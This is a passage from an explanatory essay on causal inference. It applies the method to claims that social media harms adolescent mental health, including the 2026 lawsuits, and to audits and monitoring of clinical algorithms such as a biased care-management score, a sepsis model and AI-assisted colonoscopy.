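| Consistency | Do different researchers, using different methods, find the same association? |
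| Specificity | Is the association limited to particular people and a particular outcome? |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come before the outcome? |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? |
| Plausibility | Is there a credible mechanism? |
| Coherence | Does a causal reading fit what else is known? |
| Experiment | Does the outcome change when somebody changes the exposure? |
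| Analogy | Has a similar exposure had a similar effect? |

*Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes Hill's warning that his viewpoints were not "hard and fast rules of evidence". Only temporality is close to a strict requirement, because a cause must precede its effect, as *Acute hepatitis of unknown aetiology in children* notes in applying the viewpoints to an outbreak. According to Thomley's lecture slides, *Bradford Hill Criteria*, Hill also thought that significance tests could not answer his questions about causation. Such tests show what chance can produce, and his viewpoints were meant for associations that chance does not explain.

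Hill's argument from strength worked well for tobacco. Smokers died of lung cancer at roughly ten times the rate of non-smokers, and he reasoned that any other explanation would require a feature of life so closely tied to smoking that it should be easy to detect. The argument doesn't work for a weak association, because a modest difference between users and non-users can produce one, as in the first section's example of confounding.

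Social media spread so quickly that other viewpoints are hard to apply. Temporality rules out very little, because everything else that changed around 2012 also preceded the later rise in depression. Consistency is hard to judge when the product changes between studies, since a failure to replicate a result might mean that the first study was wrong or that the platform has changed.

The gradient is also a problem. Once nearly every teenager has an account, researchers can compare only heavy users with light ones, and unhappiness may cause some of the heavy use. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose remarked that if everybody smoked twenty cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease. Similarly, comparing social media users with one another would not reveal a harm that affects them all equally. The plausibility and analogy criteria are almost too easy to satisfy, because people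 can think of a credible mechanism, and a comparison with tobacco, for most new technologies.

### Sixty thousand analyses of three surveys

Much of the argument over the strength of the association concerns Orben and Przybylski (2019), *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*. They used three surveys of adolescents, two American and one British, with 355,358 participants. The data were collected between 2007 and 2016, according to Orben's slides, *Using longitudinal data to explore young peoples social media use* (2020). Researchers analysing such surveys must decide which questions measure well-being, which measure technology use, and what else to adjust for. Orben and Przybylski warn that these decisions can produce millions or even billions of possible analyses, so a researcher who tries several may, without any dishonesty, settle on one that gives a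 striking result.

Their remedy was a *specification curve*. The researcher lists the defensible ways of analysing the data, runs all of them or a large sample, and plots the estimates in order of size. Readers can then see whether a conclusion holds across most of the curve or only at one end. *Screens Might Be as Bad for Mental Health as … Potatoes* reports that the pair ran 20,000 analyses of the British survey and 41,338 of the American ones. Technology use was associated with lower well-being, but it explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation. The association was roughly as large as the one between eating potatoes and well-being. In *Improving Transparency*, her account of the study, Orben concluded that such effects were probably too small to justify changing policy.

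The share of variation that social media use explains is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. Suppose half of all teenagers are heavy users and half are light users, and well-being follows a bell curve in each group. If use explains 0.4 percent of the variation, the two averages differ by about 0.13 standard deviations. If the threshold for depression is set so that the unhappiest 10 percent of light users fall below it, 12.4 percent of heavy users do too, a relative risk of 1.24. If the association were causal, heavy use would account for 24,000 extra cases per million heavy users. Przybylski's figure is therefore compatible with substantial harm across the population.

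Twenge and Haidt also objected that Orben and Przybylski's average combined social media with television and other screen use, and girls with boys. Some of Orben and Przybylski's analyses also adjusted for things that social media might itself affect, such as a girl's relationship with her parents, which can remove part of the effect under study. When Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reran the curves on the same surveys without these features, the median association between social media and poor mental health among girls was between 0.11 and 0.24, compared with original medians of 0.01 to 0.04. With these larger associations, about 14 to 22 percent of heavy users in the bell-curve example would fall in the depressed category. Orben and Przybylski had already rejected similar criticism, arguing that their choices were equally valid.

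The choice of outcome and subgroup clearly matters, and the case for examining girls and social media separately seems strong, because that is where the alleged harm lies. But all these analyses use the same kind of data. If unhappy teenagers go online more, every point on the curve will include that effect, and agreement among 60,000 analyses won't show that technology caused the unhappiness. Orben and Przybylski wrote, in a passage quoted in Mad in America's *Technology Not a Strong Factor in Adolescent Well-being, New Study Claims*, that they could not tell whether technology lowered well-being, low well-being increased technology use, or something else caused both.

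### Changing what people see, and switching it off

A randomised experiment avoids this problem, because a person's mood cannot influence which group she lands in. Facebook had run one on 689,003 users in January 2012. For one week it reduced the number of positive or negative posts in some users' feeds, kept other users as controls, and counted the emotional words in what they all wrote. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite.

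The largest difference was about 0.02 standard deviations. In a trial with 500 people in each group, chance typically produces a difference three times as big. The outcome was also a count of words, and someone may write a gloomier post without feeling gloomier. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* describes the outcry that followed, mainly over the lack of consent beyond Facebook's terms of service and the lack of meaningful outside ethical review. The experiment matters to the dispute over mental health chiefly because it suggests that what one person posts can affect another.

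Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, measured well-being directly. They recruited people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day. Roughly 1,700 were willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks in return for $102 or less, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to do so just before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. Their well-being improved, including by about 0.09 standard deviations on a question about feeling depressed.

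Newer and much larger trials found somewhat smaller effects. In 2025 Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues reported on about 35,000 people randomised before the 2020 election. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook for six weeks, compared with people who left for only the first of those weeks. The improvement was 0.041 for Instagram. If everybody's mood improved by 0.06, the share of people above a cut-off for depression would fall from, say, 10 percent to about 9 percent. An average of 0.06 could also result from an improvement of 0.6 in one user in ten and none in the rest. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggested that the Instagram effect came from women under 25, which fits Haidt's account, but that the Facebook effect came from people over 35, which he would not have predicted.

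These trials are good evidence that reverse causation is not the whole explanation, but the participants knew which group they were in. Many had presumably heard that social media was bad for them, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. They were also volunteers of voting age, and a break of only a few weeks could not show what years of use since childhood had done.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

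Interference, in which one person's exposure affects another's outcome, is a deeper problem that a longer trial of the same kind would not solve. Most statistical comparisons assume that a person's outcome depends only on her own exposure, but social media very likely involves a great deal of interference. A girl whose friends arrange their weekends on an app misses invitations if she deletes it, and a rumour that spreads there can still hurt her.

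Let Y(own, friends) be a girl's yearly risk of depression, where "own" is 1 if she uses the platform and 0 if she doesn't, and "friends" is 1 if her friends use it and 0 if they don't. The figures here are invented.

| | Her friends do not use it | Her friends use it |
|---|---|---|
| She does not use it | Y(0,0) = 20% | Y(0,1) = 27% |
| She uses it | Y(1,0) = 20% | Y(1,1) = 25% |

A trial that pays individual girls to leave compares the two figures in the right-hand column. It finds that leaving raises the risk from 25 to 27 percent, so the platform appears to protect its users. Yet if the platform disappeared, everybody's risk would fall from 25 to 20 percent. The effect on the whole group has two parts:

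Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] = −2 + 7 = 5 percentage points.

A trial of individuals measures only the first bracket, the effect of a person's own use, however many people take part. In the real trials this effect was slightly harmful, since people felt better after leaving. The second bracket, the effect of other people's use, could be large, small or even beneficial. Such trials miss it, as do surveys that compare users with non-users, because the non-users still live among users.

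Researchers can capture both parts by comparing whole communities that have the technology with whole communities that do not, provided that few friendships cross between them. This comparison has a smaller effective sample. Students at one college share teachers, examinations and local events, so 10,000 students at two colleges provide much less evidence about a platform's effect than 10,000 students at 200 colleges.

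### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook's expansion created such a comparison. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges in stages, checking students' college email addresses, until it opened to the general public in September 2006. Braghieri and colleagues treated this as a *natural experiment*, a change in exposure that researchers did not assign but that resembles random assignment. They worked out when Facebook reached each of 775 colleges, partly from archived copies of its front page, and linked those dates to a large health survey that students answered between 2000 and 2008.

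The order of arrival was not random. Selective colleges got Facebook earlier, and their students already had worse mental health. Comparing colleges with and without Facebook would therefore mislead, and so would comparing one college before and after, because student mental health might have been changing everywhere. *Difference-in-differences* combines the two comparisons:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before).

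Suppose 25 percent of students at college A are depressed before Facebook arrives and 30 percent a year later. At college B, which has no Facebook yet, the share goes from 22 to 25 percent. A's share rose by five points and B's by three, so the estimated effect of Facebook is two points. Subtracting one rise from the other removes the permanent gap between the colleges and anything that raised depression equally at both.

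The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without Facebook the share at A would have changed by as much as it did at B. Under this assumption, the share at A would have been 28 percent without Facebook. If it would instead have been 29 percent because A's students faced a worse job market, the true effect is one point, and the method's estimate of two points is twice as large. Researchers can't observe what would have happened at A without Facebook, but they can check whether the shares at the two colleges followed similar trends before A got Facebook.

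With many colleges and dates, Braghieri and colleagues estimated the effect by regression. In simplified form,

Y = α_g + δ_t + β × Facebook_gt + controls + error,

where Y is a student's score on an index of poor mental health, α_g is a constant for each group of colleges that received Facebook in the same semester, δ_t is a constant for each wave of the survey, and Facebook_gt is 1 if the group had access at the time and 0 otherwise. β is the effect. In their preferred version, each college has its own constant.

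From 359,827 responses, they estimated β at 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.15. This is equivalent to a two-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25 percent. They found no sign of diverging trends in the eight semesters before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college and in the same survey wave who had been exposed for different lengths of time. Longer exposure was associated with worse mental health, consistent with Hill's gradient.

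They also dealt with a flaw in the standard regression that statisticians had only recently described. When colleges get Facebook at different times, the regression compares some newcomers with colleges that already have it. If the harm is still growing at those earlier colleges, the regression subtracts part of it from the estimate. Using four newer methods that avoid such comparisons, they again found harm that increased over time.

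The survey did not record who used Facebook, so the estimate covers everyone at the college, including students who never joined. This is useful here because the estimate then includes both bracketed terms in the formula for interference. About 85 percent of students at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005, so most of the effect probably came through users.

*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) gives fair reasons not to read too much into this result. Early Facebook had profiles and lists of friends, but no content feed, no general photo sharing, and none of the recommendation algorithms that people now worry about. Its users were college students, years older than the children in Haidt's book. The participating colleges had volunteered for the survey, and the average response rate was 37 percent. Still, these weaknesses cast more doubt on extending the result to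 Instagram in 2020 than on the result for Facebook in 2005.

### How much of the decline is left to explain

The two sides disagree more about how to scale up these results than about the results themselves. Braghieri and colleagues calculated that Facebook's arrival could account for about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among American college students between 2000 and 2019. They divided an effect of 2.96 percentage points by a rise of 12.15 points, assuming that student use stayed about as common as it was in 2005 and that the effect neither changed nor accumulated. They call these assumptions strong, and their finding that harm grew with exposure conflicts with the assumption that the effect did not accumulate. Haidt might consider the figure too low because the technology became more absorbing. Odgers could accept it and still attribute three quarters of the rise to other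 causes.

Haidt's best answer to the small effects found in individual trials is that social media also harms people through its effects on the group, but there is little evidence for this so far. If other people's use did most of the damage, the effect of social media reaching a whole college should be much larger than the effect of one person quitting. The two effects were similar on comparable questions about depression, at 0.07 standard deviations for the colleges and 0.09 for the 2018 deactivation trial. Braghieri and colleagues take this as a hint that direct use matters most, but caution that the studies differ in period, population and method. Students in 2005 also had to be at a computer to experience being left out online, whereas a 13-year-old today carries a phone all day.

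A modest harmful effect on the average adult or college student now seems more likely than none. Whether social media caused most of the decline among younger teenagers is much less certain. Because classmates affect one another, trials that randomise whole schools or year groups would help more than another trial of individuals. National bans, such as the one Australia introduced for under-16s in December 2025, also avoid this problem, but they require comparing countries that differ in many other ways.

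### One claimant in Los Angeles

Courts in injury cases distinguish *general causation*, whether an exposure can cause a given kind of harm in people, from *specific causation*, whether it caused a particular claimant's harm. Population studies and Hill's viewpoints bear mainly on general causation. To move from general to specific causation, some American courts look for a relative risk above 2, where the probability of causation exceeds one half under the conditions given in the first section. In 1995 a federal appeals court, applying California law to claims over the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, required the families to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

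The court allowed that a lower relative risk might be enough when combined with other evidence about the claimant. For example, an illness might affect 10 people in 1,000 without an exposure and 15 in 1,000 with it. The relative risk is then 1.5 and the excess fraction is one third. If doctors can show that a claimant has none of the conditions responsible for 6 of the 10 background cases, her background risk falls to 4 in 1,000. If the exposure adds 5 in 1,000 to her risk, as it does for everyone else, it accounts for five ninths of her total risk, so it is more likely than not to have caused her illness. Evidence that she had another serious risk factor would lower that fraction.

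The average effect in the college study is far below the threshold. An increase from 25 to 27 percent is a relative risk of 1.08, with an excess fraction of about 7 percent, so a depressed student from one of those colleges could not have used the average effect to show that Facebook had probably caused her illness.

Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian whom court papers call K.G.M., was the first claimant to reach a verdict. She was far from an average user, having used social media compulsively since she was a small child. Her lawyers challenged the design of the platforms instead of the content on them. FOX 11 reported in *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026) that the defence questioned whether social media addiction was scientifically valid and suggested that alleged abuse by her parents had caused her problems. The second argument concerned specific causation,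 and the defence could have made it even if everyone had agreed that social media harms some children.

In March 2026, after a seven-week trial, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had caused her substantial harm. Duffy reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (2026) that the jurors assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". That reasonably describes the population data, but it does not settle the cause of one person's illness. Under California's standard instructions, jurors decide whether negligence was a substantial factor in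 the harm, and it need not be the only cause. The verdict also gives little indication of how many other teenagers the platforms have harmed.

A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). A separate New Mexico case ended in penalties of $942 million, according to The Straits Times (*Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms*, 2026). That case included findings that Meta had failed to protect children from sexual predators, so it offers little guidance on depression.

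Claims by states and school districts come closer to the population-level question, because they concern harm to large numbers of young people and do not require proof of what made a particular person ill. But the first school district due for trial settled with all the companies. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Meta settled with 47 states in August, several days into a trial in California. CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* puts the total across nearly all states and territories at up to $18 billion, of which $5 billion depends on similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. If the changes take effect on different dates in different places, researchers may get another natural experiment.

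The second Los Angeles trial never reached opening statements. Two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok, YouTube and Meta settled first, and Snap followed on 2 November, during jury selection. Sources close to Meta told the AFP news agency that the company had settled for business reasons, The Straits Times reported in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). Settling keeps a company's executives from having to testify and its internal documents from becoming public, so a settlement is weak evidence for or against the claim that these features cause harm. Thousands of similar suits remain, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test cases in March 2027, according to Infobae's *Snapchat alcanzó un acuerdo por la demanda de adicción a redes sociales* (2026).

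## Algorithms in health care, 2019 to 2026

Researchers studying social media had to infer exposure from surveys and launch dates, and they rarely saw the algorithms. The evidence is better in medicine, because health systems that score patients with an algorithm also keep records of what happens to them. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had the patients' records, the algorithm's inputs and scores, and the exact quantity it predicted.

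The algorithm was a commercial score that helped American health systems choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra support such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. In the health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for consideration, and family doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

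### A score that was right about money

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, using data from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more anaemia than White patients with the same score.

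A score R is *calibrated* across the two groups for an outcome Y if patients with the same score have the same average outcome:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

Black and White patients with the same risk score had similar medical spending the following year, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The developer had built the algorithm to predict spending, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of obstacles such as transport, work and distrust of doctors. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input.

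An auditor who compared one patient's predicted cost with the actual cost would have found nothing wrong. Doctors reviewed patients one at a time before enrolling them, but this corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random and 26.9 percent if the patients with the worst predicted health at each score had been chosen.

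To estimate the size of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The widely quoted 46.5 percent figure relies on illnesses that doctors recorded later, so no real score could be expected to match it. In a more practical test, they trained new algorithms on the same data and changed only the outcome being predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions.

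The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The cause of the disparity was unusually clear because the researchers could change one part of the algorithm, hold the rest constant and see the disparity shrink. They did not measure how many patients became sicker because they lacked a place in the programme, a number that would also depend on how much the programme helps.

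Later researchers have used the case to test ways of finding and avoiding such bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses it to examine which patient characteristics a model should include. Adding more can do harm when the model predicts a stand-in for the outcome that matters. For example, living far from a clinic may reduce a patient's spending without making her any healthier, so a model that uses distance will rank her too low. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method called AEquity on the same problem and reports that it could identify the biased outcome from 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data. A single hospital could assemble a sample of that size, but it would also need to have recorded a better outcome to compare with cost.

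*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, a 2024 audit, notes that there is still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models in use for bias. It also cites evidence that models predicting asthma attacks, psychiatric readmissions and deaths in intensive care work less well for poorer patients.

### Treating an algorithm as a drug

In 2021 Peter Embi, an American specialist in medical informatics, proposed the term *algorithmovigilance* for monitoring medical algorithms the way pharmacovigilance monitors drugs. Drug trials seldom include more than 3,000 people, so regulators expect to discover further side effects after approval. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) calls for the same expectation for AI, with repeated tests at different hospitals and times, and periodic safety reports. Under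 its proposals, patients, nurses, doctors and developers could also report a suspected "adverse AI-system reaction", using a shared vocabulary and recording details such as the software version and the events that led up to the error.

Some of the reasoning about causes carries over well from drugs to software. If a patient develops a rash, her doctor can stop the drug to see whether the rash clears, and sometimes restart it to see whether the rash returns. An engineer can run a more exact test by putting the same scan through the software again and changing one component at a time. This can explain why the output was wrong, but not what would have happened to the patient if it had been right.

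Other parts of the analogy are weaker. A tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, but an algorithm's effect depends on the local scanners, the software version and what the staff do with the result. Exposure is also harder to establish. In a study of American veterans' hospitals, doctors found more growths during colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel) where an AI tool was available. But the investigators had no record of which examinations used the tool, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The study therefore measured the effect of having the tool available. About three quarters of the doctors surveyed said they used it in more than 80 percent of screening and surveillance examinations.

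Reporting schemes would also miss some harms, as they do with drugs. A Black patient whom the care-management score ranked too low would not have known that a less biased score would have selected her, so she had nothing to report. Hospitals would learn more about such harms from active surveillance than from a better reporting form.

A poor algorithm can stay in use for a long time before anyone makes such a comparison, as happened with a system for predicting sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic records to American hospitals, offered a model that calculated each patient's risk, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University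 of Michigan. The study measured the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scored higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, which is 0.5 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. Epic's documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63.

At the alert threshold used in the study, the model flagged 18 percent of all hospital stays and still missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. A doctor could not have inferred these rates from one false alarm or one missed case, because even a good warning system produces both. The study showed that the model was inaccurate, but not that it harmed anyone, and doctors recognised many of the missed cases themselves.

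In October 2022 the American health publication STAT News reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients. Relying on antibiotic orders had been a problem because doctors who place them often already suspect infection, so a score that rises afterwards gives them no new information. Kamran and colleagues (2024) retested the original version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the model did little better than chance.

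### When a successful warning counts as an error

Kamran and colleagues showed how doctors' actions can make a model look better than it is. They can also make a good model look bad. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate if nobody intervenes. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. If the doctors respond to the warnings and prevent some of the 80 events, the hospital's records will look like this:

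| Doctors' response | Events among 200 flagged | Events among 800 not flagged | Warnings followed by an event | Events preceded by a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 40% | 80% |
| They prevent 60 events | 20 | 20 | 10% | 50% |
| They prevent 75 events | 5 | 20 | 2.5% | 20% |

The model is identical in each row. In the last row, patients have 25 events instead of 100, but the model appears worthless because flagged and unflagged patients deteriorate at the same rate of 2.5 percent. The same would happen if the hospital flagged a fifth of its patients at random. If p is the risk of a flagged patient without intervention and e is the proportion of events that doctors prevent, the observed risk is p(1 − e). The hospital can observe only this product, so if it sees 10 percent, it can't tell whether p is 40 percent and its doctors prevent three quarters of events, or p is 10 percent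 and they prevent none.

A hospital that discarded the model in the last row would bring back 75 events. Retraining on the new records could do the same less visibly, since the records would show that patients with those warning signs usually do well. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) described this problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. In the opposite error, a prediction helps cause the harm it forecasts. For example, a model might give 100 patients a 90 percent chance of dying when 60 of them would die with full treatment. If doctors withhold treatment because the outlook seems hopeless and 90 die, the prediction proves accurate even though 30 of the deaths were avoidable. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) call such cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies.

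Obermeyer and colleagues faced the same difficulty. If the care-management programme had greatly improved the health of patients with high scores, their later illnesses would have been a poor test of the score. They ran several checks to rule out a large effect. The programme had enrolled only 1.3 percent of the sample, which limited any distortion of the overall figures.

One precaution is to run a new model for some months, recording its predictions without showing them to staff. This measures p before anyone can act on the predictions, but the estimate goes out of date as patients and treatments change. To keep it current, a hospital could withhold a random selection of warnings. In the second row of the table, an unwarned patient has a 40 percent risk and a warned one a 10 percent risk. The difference directly measures the benefit of the warning, but it is also the added risk to each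 patient whose warning is withheld. Estimating the 40 percent to within five percentage points would take about 370 unwarned patients, of whom roughly 110 would deteriorate when a warning could have prevented it.

Few ethics committees would let a hospital withhold warnings at random once they had good reason to think the warnings worked. A hospital can reduce the risk to patients by randomising only those near the alert threshold, where the benefit of a warning is least certain. It can also compare the later outcomes of patients just above and just below the threshold, at the 97th percentile. These patients have almost the same expected health, so the comparison is a natural experiment on the effect of being selected. Neither approach provides much evidence about patients with very high scores.

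A statistician can instead estimate each patient's untreated risk from the records, adjusting for the treatment the patient received. This doesn't require withholding anything from patients, but the hospital must have recorded the reasons for treatment, because doctors tend to treat the patients who look worst. The method also fails if doctors treat every patient who triggers a warning, because there are then no similar untreated patients for comparison. For a model already in use, the most informative simple measure may be the total number of events, compared with a credible estimate of what that total would have been without the model. In the example, the total fell from 100 to 25 while every measure of accuracy got worse.

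### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, and removes those she finds. If she misses one, the patient still feels well and the report looks the same as one for a healthy bowel. Most adenomas never become cancerous, and those that do take years, by which time nobody can be sure whether the growth was visible during the examination. Gastroenterologists therefore judge a colonoscopist by her *adenoma detection rate*, the percentage of her examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

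AI tools that mark suspicious growths on the screen raise the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one precancerous growth, by about 8 percentage points on average, according to a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) cite that result in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, but they studied how doctors perform when the tool is off. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on the equipment switched it on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

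The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in 39 more of the 648 patients. That is about two patients per doctor in three months, which is less than the ordinary variation in one doctor's results.

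The confidence interval makes chance an unlikely explanation, but other things changed besides the use of AI. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might have lowered detection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations.

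Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether the patient was over 60, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after the centres introduced AI. But the median age had fallen from 62 to 59, and splitting patients at 60 can't fully adjust for a risk that rises steadily with age. The reason for the examination was missing from more than a third of the records. At the centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7 percent, the rate fell by 12 points, and some of that drop may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period.

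After the AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, 3 points below the original unassisted rate, although that difference could be chance. If doctors had come to depend on the AI, detection should have fallen mainly when it was off. A fall both with and without the AI fits at least as well with a change in patients or workload. Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that a trial confined to the second period would have credited the AI with raising detection from 22.4 to 25.3 percent, even though both figures are lower than before it arrived. If exposure to AI makes doctors worse without it, the comparison group in such trials no longer fairly represents ordinary care. This is a form of interference, in which one patient's AI-assisted examination affects the next patient's unassisted one.

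Attempts to find the same effect elsewhere have so far failed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. The odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes a decline as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, but after its removal their rate was not clearly different from where it started.

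The two studies tested different conditions, since the doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days and those in Norway no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Their study also ran from 2021 to 2025, so the less experienced doctors could have improved with practice, and that improvement could have hidden a loss of skill due to AI.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues comes closer to the Polish arrangement, because its doctors worked with and without AI during the same three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises the results for 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors with high initial detection rates continued to improve and those with low rates showed no significant change. The study covered only one centre, and natural improvement over the three years could again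 have hidden a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better later performance among trainees taught with AI, though they studied only six doctors. The Polish result therefore deserves further study, but the evidence that AI causes lasting loss of skill among colonoscopists is weak.

Cancer is the outcome that matters most to patients. An American conference abstract from 2026, described by HMP Global Learning Network, compared matched patients from before and after AI came into use. Between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy, 0.21 percent of the earlier group and 0.11 percent of the later group had bowel cancer. Other things also improved over those years, and a comparison of the two eras cannot separate their effects from AI's. If AI did cause the difference, it prevented one cancer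 per 1,000 examinations during the follow-up period, and any loss of unassisted skill was minor by comparison.

### What the dashboards measured

Hospitals have concentrated on whether their algorithms are running properly. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it developed for its own use. Together, the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. Crashes trigger automatic alerts. Each week, staff use control charts to check how often each algorithm ran and whether the images and patients still resemble those in its development data.

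These checks caught faults. For example, the weekly count for one brain-imaging algorithm fell to zero because technicians had renamed a type of scan and the software no longer recognised it. Specialists or radiologists also review the outputs and can correct a badly drawn outline or report an error. The checks and reviews would detect an algorithm that had broken down, but not harm from one like the care-management score, which ran exactly as its developer intended. To detect that harm, a hospital would have to compare patients' later health across groups.

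The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by 2025. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause them, so the agency's standing system for detecting harm depends largely on someone recognising a harmful event. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance encouraging manufacturers to plan how they would monitor a device's performance after it goes on sale. In September, it asked the public how to measure performance in real use and detect when it deteriorates. In January 2026, it revised its guidance on decision-support software so that some programs offering doctors a single recommendation could avoid device regulation, and with it this kind of oversight.

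There can be little published evidence about individual devices. In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (2023), McCradden, Joshi and colleagues examined IDx-DR, an FDA-authorised system that looks for eye damage in people with diabetes. Its trial had found similar accuracy across race, ethnicity and sex, but they could find no published account of continuing safety assessments after approval. They argue that anyone introducing a medical algorithm should plan from the start to measure its performance in each relevant group as well as overall.

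An update can raise an algorithm's overall detection rate while lowering it for a minority of patients. Suppose an algorithm detects 85 percent of cases of a disease in every group. An update raises this to 90 percent for the majority, who make up nine tenths of patients, and lowers it to 65 percent for the rest. Overall detection rises to 87.5 percent, so the dashboard shows an improvement, but the share of cases missed in the minority rises from 15 to 35 percent.

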